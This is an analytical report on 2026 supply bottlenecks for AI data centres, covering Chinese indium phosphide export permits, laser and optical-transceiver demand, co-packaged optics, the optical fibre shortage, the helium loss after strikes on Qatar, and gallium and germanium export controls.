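AXT needed a Chinese export permit for every customer order and waited almost five months for the first one, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s Q4/2025 revenue constrained by delay in China export permits* (2026).

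| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue | Export permits |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $9.1 million | Not yet required |
| Q1 2025 | $3.8 million | Required from 4 February |
| Q2 2025 | $3.6 million | First permit in late June |
| Q3 2025 | $13.1 million | Further permits in August |
| Q4 2025 | $8.0 million | Fewer than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | $13.6 million | Slightly more than AXT expected |
| Q2 2026 | $30.7 million | New approvals from late May |
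| Q3 2026 | $54.3 million | Still required |

Indium phosphide (InP) prices also rose. In June, *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain* (Yang, 2026) described them as soaring. AXT's gross margin across all its products rose from 22.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 56.1 percent a year later, which the company attributed to higher volume, larger wafers and higher InP prices. If unit costs had stayed the same, that change in margin would have required a 77 percent increase in AXT's average price. Higher volume probably reduced unit costs, so the actual price increase was likely smaller.

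InP also came up in the 2026 talks between the United States and China. TechNews' *磷化銦管制衝擊 AI 供應鏈！美急尋替代來源，中國本土 InP 基板廠趁勢擴產崛起* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Coherent's Anderson had joined President Trump's business delegation to China partly because of the material. China began approving a new batch of InP exports in late May, but industry sources cited in Han's *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (2026) considered the relief limited. The talks may have helped, although AXT had reported more permits earlier in the spring.

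AXT's main constraint then shifted from permits to capacity. In May its chief financial officer, Gary Fischer, called permits the most important factor in the company's growth. By November, demand was growing faster than AXT could add capacity, and its backlog had passed $500 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

Part of the recovery came from sales within China, for which AXT needs no export licence. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that China accounted for more than half of AXT's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The licensing requirement therefore gives Chinese laser makers an advantage over foreign ones. It reduces the supply to American data centres by less than AXT's lost exports would suggest, because many of those data centres buy Chinese transceivers.

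The licence requirement remains in force, but American companies are still signing long-term contracts for Chinese wafers. Semiconductor Today's *AXT announces long-term InP supply agreement with Lumentum* reports that Lumentum will pay two deposits of $43.5 million to reserve wafers until the end of 2031. In November Yunnan Germanium announced a large order from the American company Applied Optoelectronics, according to Yicai Global's *Yunnan Germanium Soars by Limit After Securing Large Indium Phosphide Order*. AXT's expansion is also in Beijing, so China can stop exports from the capacity that Lumentum's deposits fund.

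### The proposed American restriction

The United States may add its own restriction. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, over fears that China could use them to steal data or disrupt data centres. The report, carried by Gulf Times as *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026), said that officials hoped to publish the measure within the year but might still change or drop it.

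Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco have all lobbied against the proposed ban. A lawyer for a technology trade group said in *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026) that a ban could bring data centre construction almost to a halt. The group represents companies that would have to find other suppliers, so this is probably close to the worst case. The plan was still moving forward on 18 November, according to *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026), another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne, though the administration could still shelve it.

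A ban on new models would leave current ones on sale, so its effect would grow as data centres moved to faster transceivers. Company executives told officials that their companies might need up to a decade to comply. Coherent and Lumentum make competing transceivers, but at their present scale they could not replace the Chinese suppliers. The executives also warned that China might respond by banning exports of indium phosphide, which would cut off wafers to American laser makers just as their customers needed more lasers.

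## Optical links, co-packaged optics and copper

The number of lasers in a data centre depends on how the network connects its accelerators, so demand for optics can grow faster than the number of accelerators. Copper still carries most of the traffic inside a rack, which keeps laser demand far lower than it would otherwise be. Co-packaged optics (CPO) entered volume production in 2026, but in quantities too small to relieve the laser shortage that year.

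### Why larger clusters need more optics per accelerator

Large clusters connect their accelerators through tiers of switches. In a non-blocking network, any half of the accelerators can send data to the other half at full speed, so each switch below the top tier needs as much capacity upwards as downwards. If every switch has *k* ports, a bottom switch connects *k*/2 accelerators and uses its other *k*/2 ports for links to the second tier. With two tiers, each top switch can connect to *k* bottom switches, so the network can serve *k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2 accelerators. A third tier joins *k* groups of (*k*/2)² accelerators each, or *k*³/4 in total. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026), gives the general formula 2(*k*/2)^L for L tiers.

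Each tier has to carry the full traffic of every accelerator, which takes one link per accelerator. An optical link has a transceiver at each end, so each all-optical tier adds two transceivers per accelerator.

| Ports per switch | Tiers | Accelerators served | Transceivers per accelerator | Transceivers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 | 8,192 |
| 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 6 | 393,216 |
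| 128 | 2 | 8,192 | 4 | 32,768 |
| 128 | 3 | 524,288 | 6 | 3,145,728 |

With 128-port switches, a cluster that grows from 8,192 to 65,536 accelerators needs a third tier of switches, so it uses 12 times as many transceivers for 8 times as many accelerators.

The rule fits a real design, a two-tier cluster of 18,432 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. Patel and colleagues count 18,432 transceivers of 800 gigabits per second (800G) and 27,648 of 1.6 terabits per second in the cluster. Each 1.6-terabit transceiver serves two 800G ports, so the total is equivalent to 73,728 of the 800G transceivers, or exactly four per GPU.

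Adding a third tier of switches raises the number of transceivers per accelerator by half. Networks of up to about half a million accelerators don't need a fourth, because three tiers of 128-port switches can connect that many. Faster links also increase demand for optical components. Nvidia doubled each GPU's connection to this network from 400 gigabits per second on the H100 to 800 on the GB300. Operators can use fewer transceivers by giving the upper tiers less capacity than the non-blocking rule requires, but this slows traffic between distant accelerators.

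TrendForce expected optical transceiver shipments to grow about 50 percent a year, from 26.5 million in 2023 to more than 92 million in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026*. AI computing capacity grew faster, but individual chips and transceivers also became more powerful, so these figures do not show whether the number of transceivers grew faster than the number of accelerators.

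Demand for optics could increase much more if the links inside racks also became optical. The calculations above cover only the scale-out network, which connects racks. A separate scale-up network links the accelerators within a rack so closely that they can share memory. On Nvidia's Blackwell, this network runs on copper and carries 7,200 gigabits per second per GPU, nine times as much as the scale-out link. Moving one tier of that traffic to optical links would require the equivalent of eighteen 800G transceivers per GPU, on top of the present four or six.

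### How far copper reaches

A signal in a copper cable weakens with distance, and it weakens faster at higher frequencies. High-frequency current flows only in a thin skin of the wire, so resistance rises with roughly the square root of the frequency. Losses in the insulation rise in direct proportion, as they do in circuit boards. A receiver can recover a signal only up to a certain loss in decibels, and decibels add up along the cable:

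reach = tolerable loss / loss per metre

Doubling a lane's data rate without changing the encoding also doubles the frequency. The loss per metre then rises by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and the reach falls to between 50 and 71 percent of what it was.

Patel and colleagues put copper's limit at two metres at 200 gigabits per second per lane. Borecraft's *TSMC’s silicon photonics capacity is the next AI bottleneck*, a digest of trade reports, puts it at about one metre for cables without amplifying chips. Doubling the lane speed again would cut the two-metre limit to between 1 and 1.4 metres, less than the height of a rack. Engineers could instead put more bits into each symbol, but the signal levels would then be closer together and noise would cause more errors. Nvidia avoided the problem in its Rubin generation by sending data in both directions at once over the same wires.

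Copper is usually the better choice over the distances it can reach, because it needs no laser, adds little delay and seldom fails. Nvidia has therefore moved accelerators closer together. Its earlier servers joined 8 GPUs over copper, the GB200 rack joins 72, and Nvidia designed its Kyber rack for 144 larger packages. Such dense racks are difficult to power and cool. Drew Alduino, who directs optical infrastructure at Meta, said in a talk reported by Converge Digest that some of Meta's newest computers span two racks and take up six once the cooling is included. Making even one copper connection between the two computing racks is difficult.

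Nvidia's March 2026 plans include both copper and optical links, according to Liu's *Nvidia signals optical future, but materials shortages stand in the way*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects copper to remain usable inside the rack through 2028. If Tan is right, demand for lasers from optical links inside the rack, the largest potential source, is still at least two years away.

### How co-packaged optics works

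In an ordinary switch, the signal travels 15 to 30 centimetres over copper from the switch chip to a transceiver in the front panel. It arrives so distorted that the transceiver needs a digital signal processor (DSP) to restore it, and the DSP uses about half of the transceiver's power. Co-packaged optics (CPO) removes the need for the DSP by converting the signal to light in an optical engine beside the switch chip. NVIDIA says this reduces the electrical loss from 22 decibels to about 4, so 40 percent of the signal's power arrives instead of 0.6 percent.

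An optical engine contains two chips bonded together. The photonic chip guides and modulates the light, while the electronic chip drives the modulators and amplifies incoming signals. Nvidia's modulators are silicon rings, a type that measures 5 to 15 micrometres across. A small voltage switches them, but a small change in temperature does too, so each ring needs precise temperature control.

Designers usually keep the laser out of the package, because lasers fail more often than the other parts and age faster in heat. Removable modules send steady light to the optical engines through fibres. Lockwood reports in *Spectrum-X Photonics* that 18 such modules supply 144 ports of 800G in Nvidia's Quantum-X switch, or eight ports each. Patel and colleagues estimate that each laser has to emit about 280 milliwatts, because light is lost at every connector. A continuous-wave laser that the Taiwanese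 manufacturer GCS had certified by early 2026 emits 70 milliwatts, about a quarter of that.

CPO uses less power per port than ordinary transceivers. Meta measured the difference on Broadcom's Bailly switch, Patel and colleagues estimated it for Nvidia's Quantum-X, and NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* gives Nvidia's own figures, which are converted to 800G in the table.

| Basis | Pluggable transceiver (W per 800G) | CPO (W per 800G) | Saving |
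|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's measurement | 15 | 5.4 | 64% |
| Patel and colleagues' estimate | 16–17 | 4–5 | 73% |
| Nvidia's figures | 15 | 4.5 | 70% |

The figures for pluggable modules agree with *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), which gives 21 picojoules per bit for a typical module, or 16.8 watts at 800G.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) reduces a whole cluster's power use only slightly. Patel and colleagues calculate that 200,000 GB300 GPUs on a three-tier network draw 435 megawatts, of which the pluggable transceivers use 17. Replacing these transceivers with CPO cuts the network's power by 23 percent, but the network accounts for only 9 percent of the total. The cluster therefore saves about 2 percent, enough to power another 4,000 GPUs. Removing a network tier as well raises the saving to 4 percent.

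Linear pluggable optics offer part of this saving with much less disruption. They remove the DSP from the module and rely on the switch chip to send a clean enough signal. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) puts their power saving at 30 to 50 percent per module. It also cites the view of Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, that they are about as efficient as CPO for the 1.6-terabit generation. The measurements above favour CPO, but by Patel and colleagues' figures the difference is less than 1 percent of the cluster's power. Linear modules need as many lasers as ordinary ones, so they do not ease the laser shortage.

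### Yield, testing and repair

A package with many optical engines is hard to make without a fault. Nvidia's Spectrum-X switch package has 36 engines, 32 active and four spare, soldered to a substrate of 110 by 110 millimetres, more than twice the area of a Blackwell package. If each engine had a 98 percent chance of working (an invented figure), only 52 percent of packages with exactly 32 engines would be fully usable. Adding four spares would raise that to more than 99.9 percent if a spare could replace any failed engine, though real spares may be less flexible.

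The next difficulty is attaching the fibres, because workers or machines have to align each one with the photonic chip to within a micrometre. Much of this work is still manual, and each extra fibre increases the risk of ruining the unit. Testing takes longer than for ordinary chips because the tester must supply light and electrical signals together. TSMC prefers optical engines that take in light through their top surface, partly because it can test them before cutting up the wafer.

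Technicians can swap a faulty pluggable module in seconds. With co-packaged optics (CPO), they may have to remove the whole switch and open it, as ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* points out. Patel and colleagues estimate that an unrepairable failure in the Broadcom switch would disable 64 ports.

Meta ran 15 of these switches for about 11 months, or 15 million port-hours. The mean time between failures was 2.6 million hours per 400-gigabit port, compared with 0.5 to 1 million for pluggable modules. These figures imply only about six failures, so the true mean could be from about 1.1 to 6.8 million hours. CPO is probably more reliable, but the test doesn't show by how much. Alduino cautioned that link interruptions, which firmware faults can also cause, matter more to a training run than broken components.

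### Deployment by late 2026

TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia had begun shipping Spectrum-X to selected partners and that Broadcom was making limited shipments of Bailly. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the early adopters.

On 16 November, the cloud company Lambda announced what it called the first large-scale deployment of co-packaged optics. It connects more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Quebec through Quantum-X switches. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a press release, reports Lambda's own comparison with pluggable optics. Throughput was the same, delays were 4 to 10 percent shorter, and the optics ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C. Connecting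 10,368 accelerators through two tiers of 144-port switches would take 216 switches, so a single small production run could supply a deployment of this size.

In January 2026, Patel and colleagues expected 10,000 to 15,000 switches with co-packaged optics (CPO) to ship that year. At 144 ports each, these would provide 1.4 to 2.2 million ports. TrendForce forecast nearly 63 million pluggable transceivers of 800G or more, so CPO would replace the equivalent of only 2 to 3 percent of that number. TrendForce expects the main increase in CPO in 2027 and 2028.

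Many customers are hedging in the meantime. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, describes growing interest in NPO, a compromise that places the optical engine near the chip but on a separate substrate, so that technicians can still remove it. Arista has proposed XPO, a denser pluggable module that could reach mass production in 2027, ahead of CPO, according to DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026). Patel and colleagues consider Google the most reluctant of the large cloud companies to adopt CPO because it puts reliability first.

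### Whether it needs fewer lasers

Nvidia says its CPO switches use a quarter as many lasers as an equivalent set of pluggable modules. If each pluggable module has four electro-absorption modulated lasers, CPO uses one laser per 800G port. Because of the laser shortage, cloud companies have been switching to modules with continuous-wave lasers, which can also use one laser per 800G port. CPO may therefore save no lasers compared with those modules.

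CPO needs high-power lasers, which Tom's Hardware describes as harder to make than those in conventional modules. These lasers also have larger chips, which reduces the amount of indium phosphide that CPO saves. CPO switches replace only the transceivers at the switch end of a link, while the accelerator end keeps an ordinary module.

TrendForce identifies three limits on the production of co-packaged optics (CPO): the yield of optical engines, capacity for silicon photonics wafers, and advanced packaging, for which CPO switches compete with AI chips. Many of these constraints depend on TSMC. Nvidia uses TSMC's COUPE process to make optical engines, and Broadcom and the start-up Ayar Labs plan to adopt it.

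CPO switches added little to the load on packaging in 2026. Even 15,000 switches with four packages each would need only 60,000 packages, while TSMC's CoWoS lines could produce about 1.8 million accelerator packages a month at the capacity expected for the end of the year. Putting CPO in the accelerators would add much more. A Rubin GPU exchanges 14.4 terabits per second with its neighbours, which would take nine engines of 1.6 terabits per second each. A million such GPUs would need 9 million engines, and larger substrates to hold them. Patel and colleagues doubted that suppliers could manage such volumes in 2027 and expected Nvidia to wait for Feynman, the generation that Borecraft dates to 2028. By then CPO could well move the shortage from laser makers to TSMC and the substrate makers.

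### Other ways to need fewer lasers

One laser can serve more than four lanes, but that requires an even stronger laser or more sensitive receivers. A comb laser, which emits many evenly spaced wavelengths from one device, lets a single fibre carry many lanes. Nvidia has named comb laser makers among its partners, but its switches still use standard lasers.

Vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) avoid indium phosphide altogether because they are made from gallium arsenide. They emit light upwards from the face of the chip and already serve many short links. Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, argue that they are cheap, reliable and efficient enough to replace copper between accelerators. Many lanes would run in parallel, so no single laser would have to be very fast. VCSELs usually reach only tens of metres, which is enough for neighbouring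 racks but not for a large building. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has discussed VCSELs but do not consider them an immediate priority for the company.

Optical circuit switches reduce the number of transceivers a network needs because they steer light from one fibre to another, using tiny mirrors or similar parts, without converting it to an electrical signal. If they replace the top tier of ordinary switches, the links to that tier need transceivers only at their lower ends. A three-tier network then needs five transceivers per accelerator instead of six, and a two-tier network needs three instead of four. Circuit switches typically take milliseconds to change a path, so they can't direct each packet separately as ordinary switches do. They suit training runs, whose traffic is predictable, and Google has used them in its data centres for years.

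Flatter networks, with fewer tiers of switches, save more. The number of accelerators that two tiers can serve grows with the square of the port count, so splitting each port of a 128-port switch into four slower ones raises the limit from 8,192 accelerators to 131,072. Nvidia's largest Spectrum-X switch combines four switch chips in one box to reach the same limit with 512 full-speed ports. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators could then drop its third tier and a third of its transceivers. Flatter networks don't require CPO, since Nvidia sells a pluggable version of the 144-port Quantum switch. For an operator short of lasers, a flatter network is probably the most practical of these options, though the operator has to choose it before building the network.

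### The fibre shortage of 2026

Optical fibre also ran short in 2026. Manufacturers make it by depositing very pure silica to form a thick rod, called a preform, then heating the rod and quickly drawing it into a thread. Adding preform capacity takes 18 to 24 months, according to TrendForce research reported by 蘇 (2026) in *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨*.

TrendForce estimates demand for optical fibre in 2026 at 577 million fibre-kilometres and the shortfall at 180 million, or 31 percent. Factories were running at 92 percent of capacity, and stocks had fallen from four months' supply in 2024 to one. Running every factory at full capacity would close less than a fifth of the shortfall. Data centres account for 18 to 20 percent of demand, or at most 115 million fibre-kilometres. If these figures are right, fibre would have been short even without data centres, so AI made the shortage worse but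 cannot be its only cause. TrendForce expects the data-centre share to reach 30 to 35 percent in 2027.

Fibre prices began to rise at the end of 2025. Ali reports in *Optical fibre prices rise as preform availability tightens*, written for the research firm CRU, that the price of bare fibre in China rose by more than 80 percent between November 2025 and January 2026. TrendForce expects average spot prices in 2026 to be about 2.8 times the 2025 level for backbone fibre, 3.7 times for ordinary telecom fibre and more than 5 times for the bend-resistant fibre used inside data centres. In September, standard fibre cost 85 to 120 yuan per kilometre, roughly $12 to $17, according to 李 in *康宁签下Verizon数十亿美元光纤长单，AI需求从芯片层外溢至电信运营商*.

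AI companies can easily afford fibre at these prices. In a two-tier network with eight fibres per link and an average length of 50 metres, each accelerator needs 0.8 kilometres of fibre, which costs less than $14 at the top of that range. Finished cable with connectors costs much more, but still little compared with a GPU. The price matters more to telecom companies, which lay fibre over long distances. They also have less fibre to buy, because manufacturers have moved production from telecom fibre to more profitable types for data centres and drones, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers are consuming fiber optic cable faster than suppliers* reports.

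Large buyers responded with long contracts. Meta signed a $6 billion agreement with the American manufacturer Corning in January 2026, and Amazon signed one worth billions. Nvidia is helping Corning raise its fibre capacity by more than 50 percent. In September, AT&T agreed to buy more than $3 billion of fibre (Blackman, 2026, *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning*), and Verizon reserved 129 million fibre-kilometres for 2027 to 2032. The average yearly volume in Verizon's contract equals almost 4 percent of world demand in 2026.

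Chinese producers are expanding too. DIGITIMES's *AI computing demand lifts fiber prices and volume* (2026) names the established maker FiberHome and several newcomers from other industries. Preform plants begun in mid-2026 would open in 2028, which fits TrendForce's forecast that fibre will remain in short supply until at least then.

### Whether optics delayed a large cluster

There is no publicly documented case of a large AI cluster opening late because it lacked lasers, transceivers or fibre. The clearest evidence of longer waits comes from a white paper that the network operator RETN published in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026), orders for optical equipment that used to take about three months now take 12 to 15 months, and some take 18 or more. For sites away from the established data-centre hubs, operators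 now begin arranging connections two to five years before opening, up from one to two years. The white paper's fibre prices match TrendForce's, so they are probably not an independent estimate.

A company that kept to its old ordering schedule would receive its equipment 9 to 12 months late, but ordering a year earlier would avoid the delay. The largest AI companies have reserved lasers and fibre for years to come. They may also have had delays they didn't disclose, since a company has little reason to tell investors that its accelerators are idle. Smaller cloud companies and telecom operators are more likely to have had delays, but these would rarely make the news.

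## Interrupted supplies of helium, gallium and germanium

War or export policy can cut off existing supplies of helium, gallium and germanium, whereas the problem with substrates, glass cloth and lasers was that their makers could not expand as fast as customers wanted. Buyers who are cut off have no time to order early, so they depend on their stocks and on other suppliers. The most serious such interruption began in March 2026, when Qatar, which supplied a third of the world's helium, stopped production. No chip maker appears to have reported lost output as a result.

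### What helium does in a chip factory

Helium's most important use in a fab is cooling wafers. In an etching machine, plasma (an electrically charged gas) removes material from the wafer and heats it. The chamber is close to a vacuum, and the wafer touches the plate beneath it only at scattered high points, so little heat can escape. The machine therefore feeds helium into the gap between wafer and plate. Because its atoms are light and fast, helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen. With poor cooling, some parts of the wafer would get hotter than others, and the etched features would vary in width.

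Fabs also use helium to purge reactive gases from chambers and pipes, and to test for leaks. A technician sprays helium around the joints of a vacuum chamber while a detector samples the gas inside. Air contains only about 5 parts per million of helium, so even a small reading points to a leak. Surya Iyer, president of the American chip maker Polar Semiconductor, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium, according to 张. Optical fibre makers also need helium to cool newly drawn glass.

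### Why it is hard to replace or store

Argon could replace helium for some purging. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, lists other rare gases as substitutes where a process needs only an inert atmosphere. Helium is harder to replace for cooling. Hydrogen conducts heat better, but it burns and can react with materials on the wafer. Neon is inert but conducts heat only a third as well as helium. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State University, said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might cost 10,000 times as much.

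Even if Chan's figure is far too high, there isn't enough neon to replace the helium that chip makers use. The world produced about 0.8 million cubic metres of neon in 2025, compared with 190 million of helium. Chip makers account for an estimated 10 to 15 percent of helium demand (Krugel, 2026, *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*). That is 19 to 28 million cubic metres, so the world's entire neon output could replace at most about 4 percent of that.

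Recycling could reduce the need for new helium. Goodin notes that large users in the United States seldom recycle it, although closed-loop systems are becoming more common. A fab without such a system would have to add pipes, pumps and purifiers to machines in constant use, so recycling could do little in the first weeks of a shortage.

Helium has the lowest boiling point of any substance, −269 °C. Sellers ship it overseas as a liquid in insulated containers, but it slowly warms and boils off, and the containers keep it cold for only about six weeks. Longer storage requires sealed underground caverns, which few places have. The US government kept a national reserve in Texas until it completed the sale of the reserve to Messer, an industrial gas company, in 2024, according to St. John (2026), in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*.

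### What happened to Qatar's output

Producers separate most helium from natural gas, so a gas plant that shuts down also stops producing helium. On 2 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, drones launched from Iran hit Qatar's gas facilities. The state company QatarEnergy halted production of liquefied natural gas (LNG) "and associated products", according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of Qatar.

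Further strikes on 18 and 19 March damaged two of the country's 14 LNG production lines. QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, told El Dahan, Mills and Saba of Reuters that the damage would reduce helium output by 14 percent. The trade publication AOG Digital reports the company's figure for the loss as 309.54 million cubic feet a year. That equals 8.6 million cubic metres, or 14 percent of Goodin's estimate of Qatar's 2025 output, which matches al-Kaabi's figure.

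The damage to the plant was a much smaller problem than the general halt and the closed strait. Official production figures for 2026 are not yet available, but output in 2025 gives a sense of the possible losses.

| Loss | Million m³ in a year | Share of 2025 world output |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged production lines only | 8.6 | 5% |
| No Qatari exports for 4 months | 21 | 11% |
| No Qatari exports for 10 months | 53 | 28% |
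| No Qatari exports for a year | 63 | 33% |

Anish Kapadia of the consultancy AKAP Energy estimated early on that 11 percent of world helium supply would be lost in 2026, according to Industrial Info's *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts* (2026). This now looks like the low end. Egypt Independent's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026) reported that in late June, almost four months after the halt, Qatar's prime minister still expected normal LNG production to be a few weeks away. Helium production partly resumed in the second half of the year, according to 张, but shipping through the strait remained far below its earlier level. The loss for 2026 is therefore probably between 11 and 28 percent of world supply.

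Other governments made the shortage worse by limiting exports to protect their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April. China temporarily banned them on 10 July, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*. China produces less than 2 percent of the world's helium, so its ban removed little supply. But the ban suggested that officials did not expect the shortage to end soon.

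In early December al-Kaabi said the damaged lines would return to service between mid and late 2029. *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27* (Varghese, 2026) reports that QatarEnergy will periodically extend its other contract suspensions, depending on conditions in the strait.

### Prices

Helium spot prices had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026). 张 gives a range of $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet that month, below an earlier peak of more than $2,000. Tripling Goodin's estimated 2025 base price of about $330 gives about $990, which is within that range.

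Customers with contracts fared better. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) reported that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of more than 30 percent from July.

Imported helium in China cost 90 to 95 yuan per cubic metre at the end of November, according to 张, about 10 yuan less than the top price in 张's October report. That is roughly $360 per thousand cubic feet, well below the international spot price. The export ban probably kept Chinese prices down, as did Russian helium, which American and European sanctions keep out of other markets.

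### How chip makers coped

Asian chip makers were badly exposed to interruptions in helium supply from the Gulf. Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). This trade category includes helium. Barclays estimates that South Korean manufacturers bought 55 percent of their helium from the Gulf states in 2025.

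Taiwan and South Korea replaced much of their lost supply with American helium. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had become the leading source for all three countries by July. 张 reports that American exports rose by 70 percent. If the increase was in volume and lasted a year, it would add 27 million cubic metres, or two fifths of Qatar's output. But it would leave only about 24 million cubic metres of the annual US supply for American users, who consumed 51 million in 2025. Suppliers therefore had to sell less at home or draw on stored helium, which 张 says some were doing. Exports cannot stay that high for long without new production.

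Companies and outside observers disagreed about how much helium chip makers had in stock. Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation, a Canadian research organisation, told Krugel that big Asian chip makers tend to keep little in reserve. The memory maker SK Hynix said in March that it had enough and that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors in April that the company had safety stock and several suppliers in different regions, according to ARY News' *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026). These accounts could both be true if stocks last several weeks, which is short compared with a shortage of many months but long enough to arrange shipments from elsewhere.

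Both company statements were predictions made early in the war, and later evidence is consistent with them. About ten weeks into the war, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found "no measurable effects" on the chip industry's sales or production. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries but did not report a stoppage.

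Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was more worried and called helium an overlooked bottleneck, according to *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June* (Zafar, 2026). He was warning about what could happen and did not name any chips that Intel had failed to make. A small loss at one fab could still have gone unnoticed, because companies rarely publish the reasons for minor changes in output.

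### Gallium and germanium

Gallium and germanium are also by-products. Refiners obtain gallium mainly from aluminium ore and germanium from zinc ore and coal. China produces nearly all newly refined gallium and is the largest producer of germanium, so its export rules affect the whole market.

AI data centres use gallium arsenide lasers in short optical links and gallium nitride transistors in some power supplies. Germanium goes into the glass cores of optical fibres and the light detectors on silicon photonic chips. Chip makers also deposit thin layers of silicon and germanium when they build advanced transistors.

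Each wafer uses little germanium or gallium. A layer of pure germanium 50 nanometres thick over a whole 300-millimetre wafer would weigh about 19 milligrams, although deposition wastes more than that. A 6-inch gallium arsenide wafer contains about 30 grams of gallium, which would cost $60 at an assumed $2,000 per kilogram, spread over about 100,000 laser chips.

China has changed its rules several times since 2023.

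| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | China begins to require export licences for gallium and germanium |
| 3 December 2024 | Announcement No. 46 bars exports of both to the United States "in principle" |
| November 2025 | China suspends that ban until 27 November 2026 |
| 24 November 2026 | China extends the suspension until 27 January 2027 |

The latest extension of the suspension, announced in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), also covers antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond. It does not remove the 2023 licence requirement. A separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

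The first suspension of China's export ban lasted a year, and the extension lasts two months. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) link the extension's length to the timing of the US-China trade truce. An American company that orders gallium in December for delivery in February cannot be sure that China will allow the exporter to ship it.

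There appears to be no public report of an AI chip maker losing output because of these controls. TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025, when the ban on exports to the United States was in force for most of the year. This is weak evidence that chip makers could do without Chinese material, because TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan and the ban did not cover exports there. American makers of lasers, power chips and fibre were more exposed. They could use stocks, recycled metal and suppliers in other countries, but a ban that also covered Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would be much harder to cope with.

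### When a small cost protects production

A factory can absorb a large increase in the price of a material if it spends little on that material to begin with:

rise in unit cost = share of unit cost × (new price / old price − 1)

If helium makes up 0.2 percent of the cost of a chip and its price triples, the chip costs 0.4 percent more to make. Stopping production would cost the chipmaker far more, because it would still have to pay for its machines, buildings and staff.

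Helium's actual share is probably about this small. Chip makers use 19 to 28 million cubic metres a year, which would cost $230 million to $340 million at the 2025 base price. If they paid three times that price for all of it, the industry's extra cost would be less than half a percent of the $158 billion in revenue that TSMC alone expected for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

TechInsights reports that GlobalFoundries, which makes older and cheaper types of chip, expected its efforts to secure supplies to reduce its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. If a tripling of helium prices caused the whole reduction, helium had previously cost the company about 0.25 percent of revenue. At that share, the price would have to rise about a hundredfold to eliminate a gross margin of 25 percent.

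A small cost share also helps chip makers outbid other users. Suppose they use 15 percent of the world's helium and supply falls by 28 percent. They can keep using the same amount if everyone else uses a third less. That would be painful, but lifting gas, welding and diving account for 30 percent of American use, according to Goodin's figures, and other gases can replace helium in many of those applications. Hospitals and laboratories have fewer alternatives and may lose supplies to chip makers that can pay more.

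Chip makers can get helium by outbidding other users, who take most of the supply. Buyers of T-glass are less able to do this because AI companies have already booked much of the best grade.

Offering a higher price also helps less when suppliers ration by contract. If a helium supplier cuts every customer's deliveries by 20 percent, a chip maker willing to pay ten times the price loses the same share as a balloon shop, unless it can buy more on the spot market. An export ban has a similar effect, because suppliers cannot legally make a prohibited shipment at any price.

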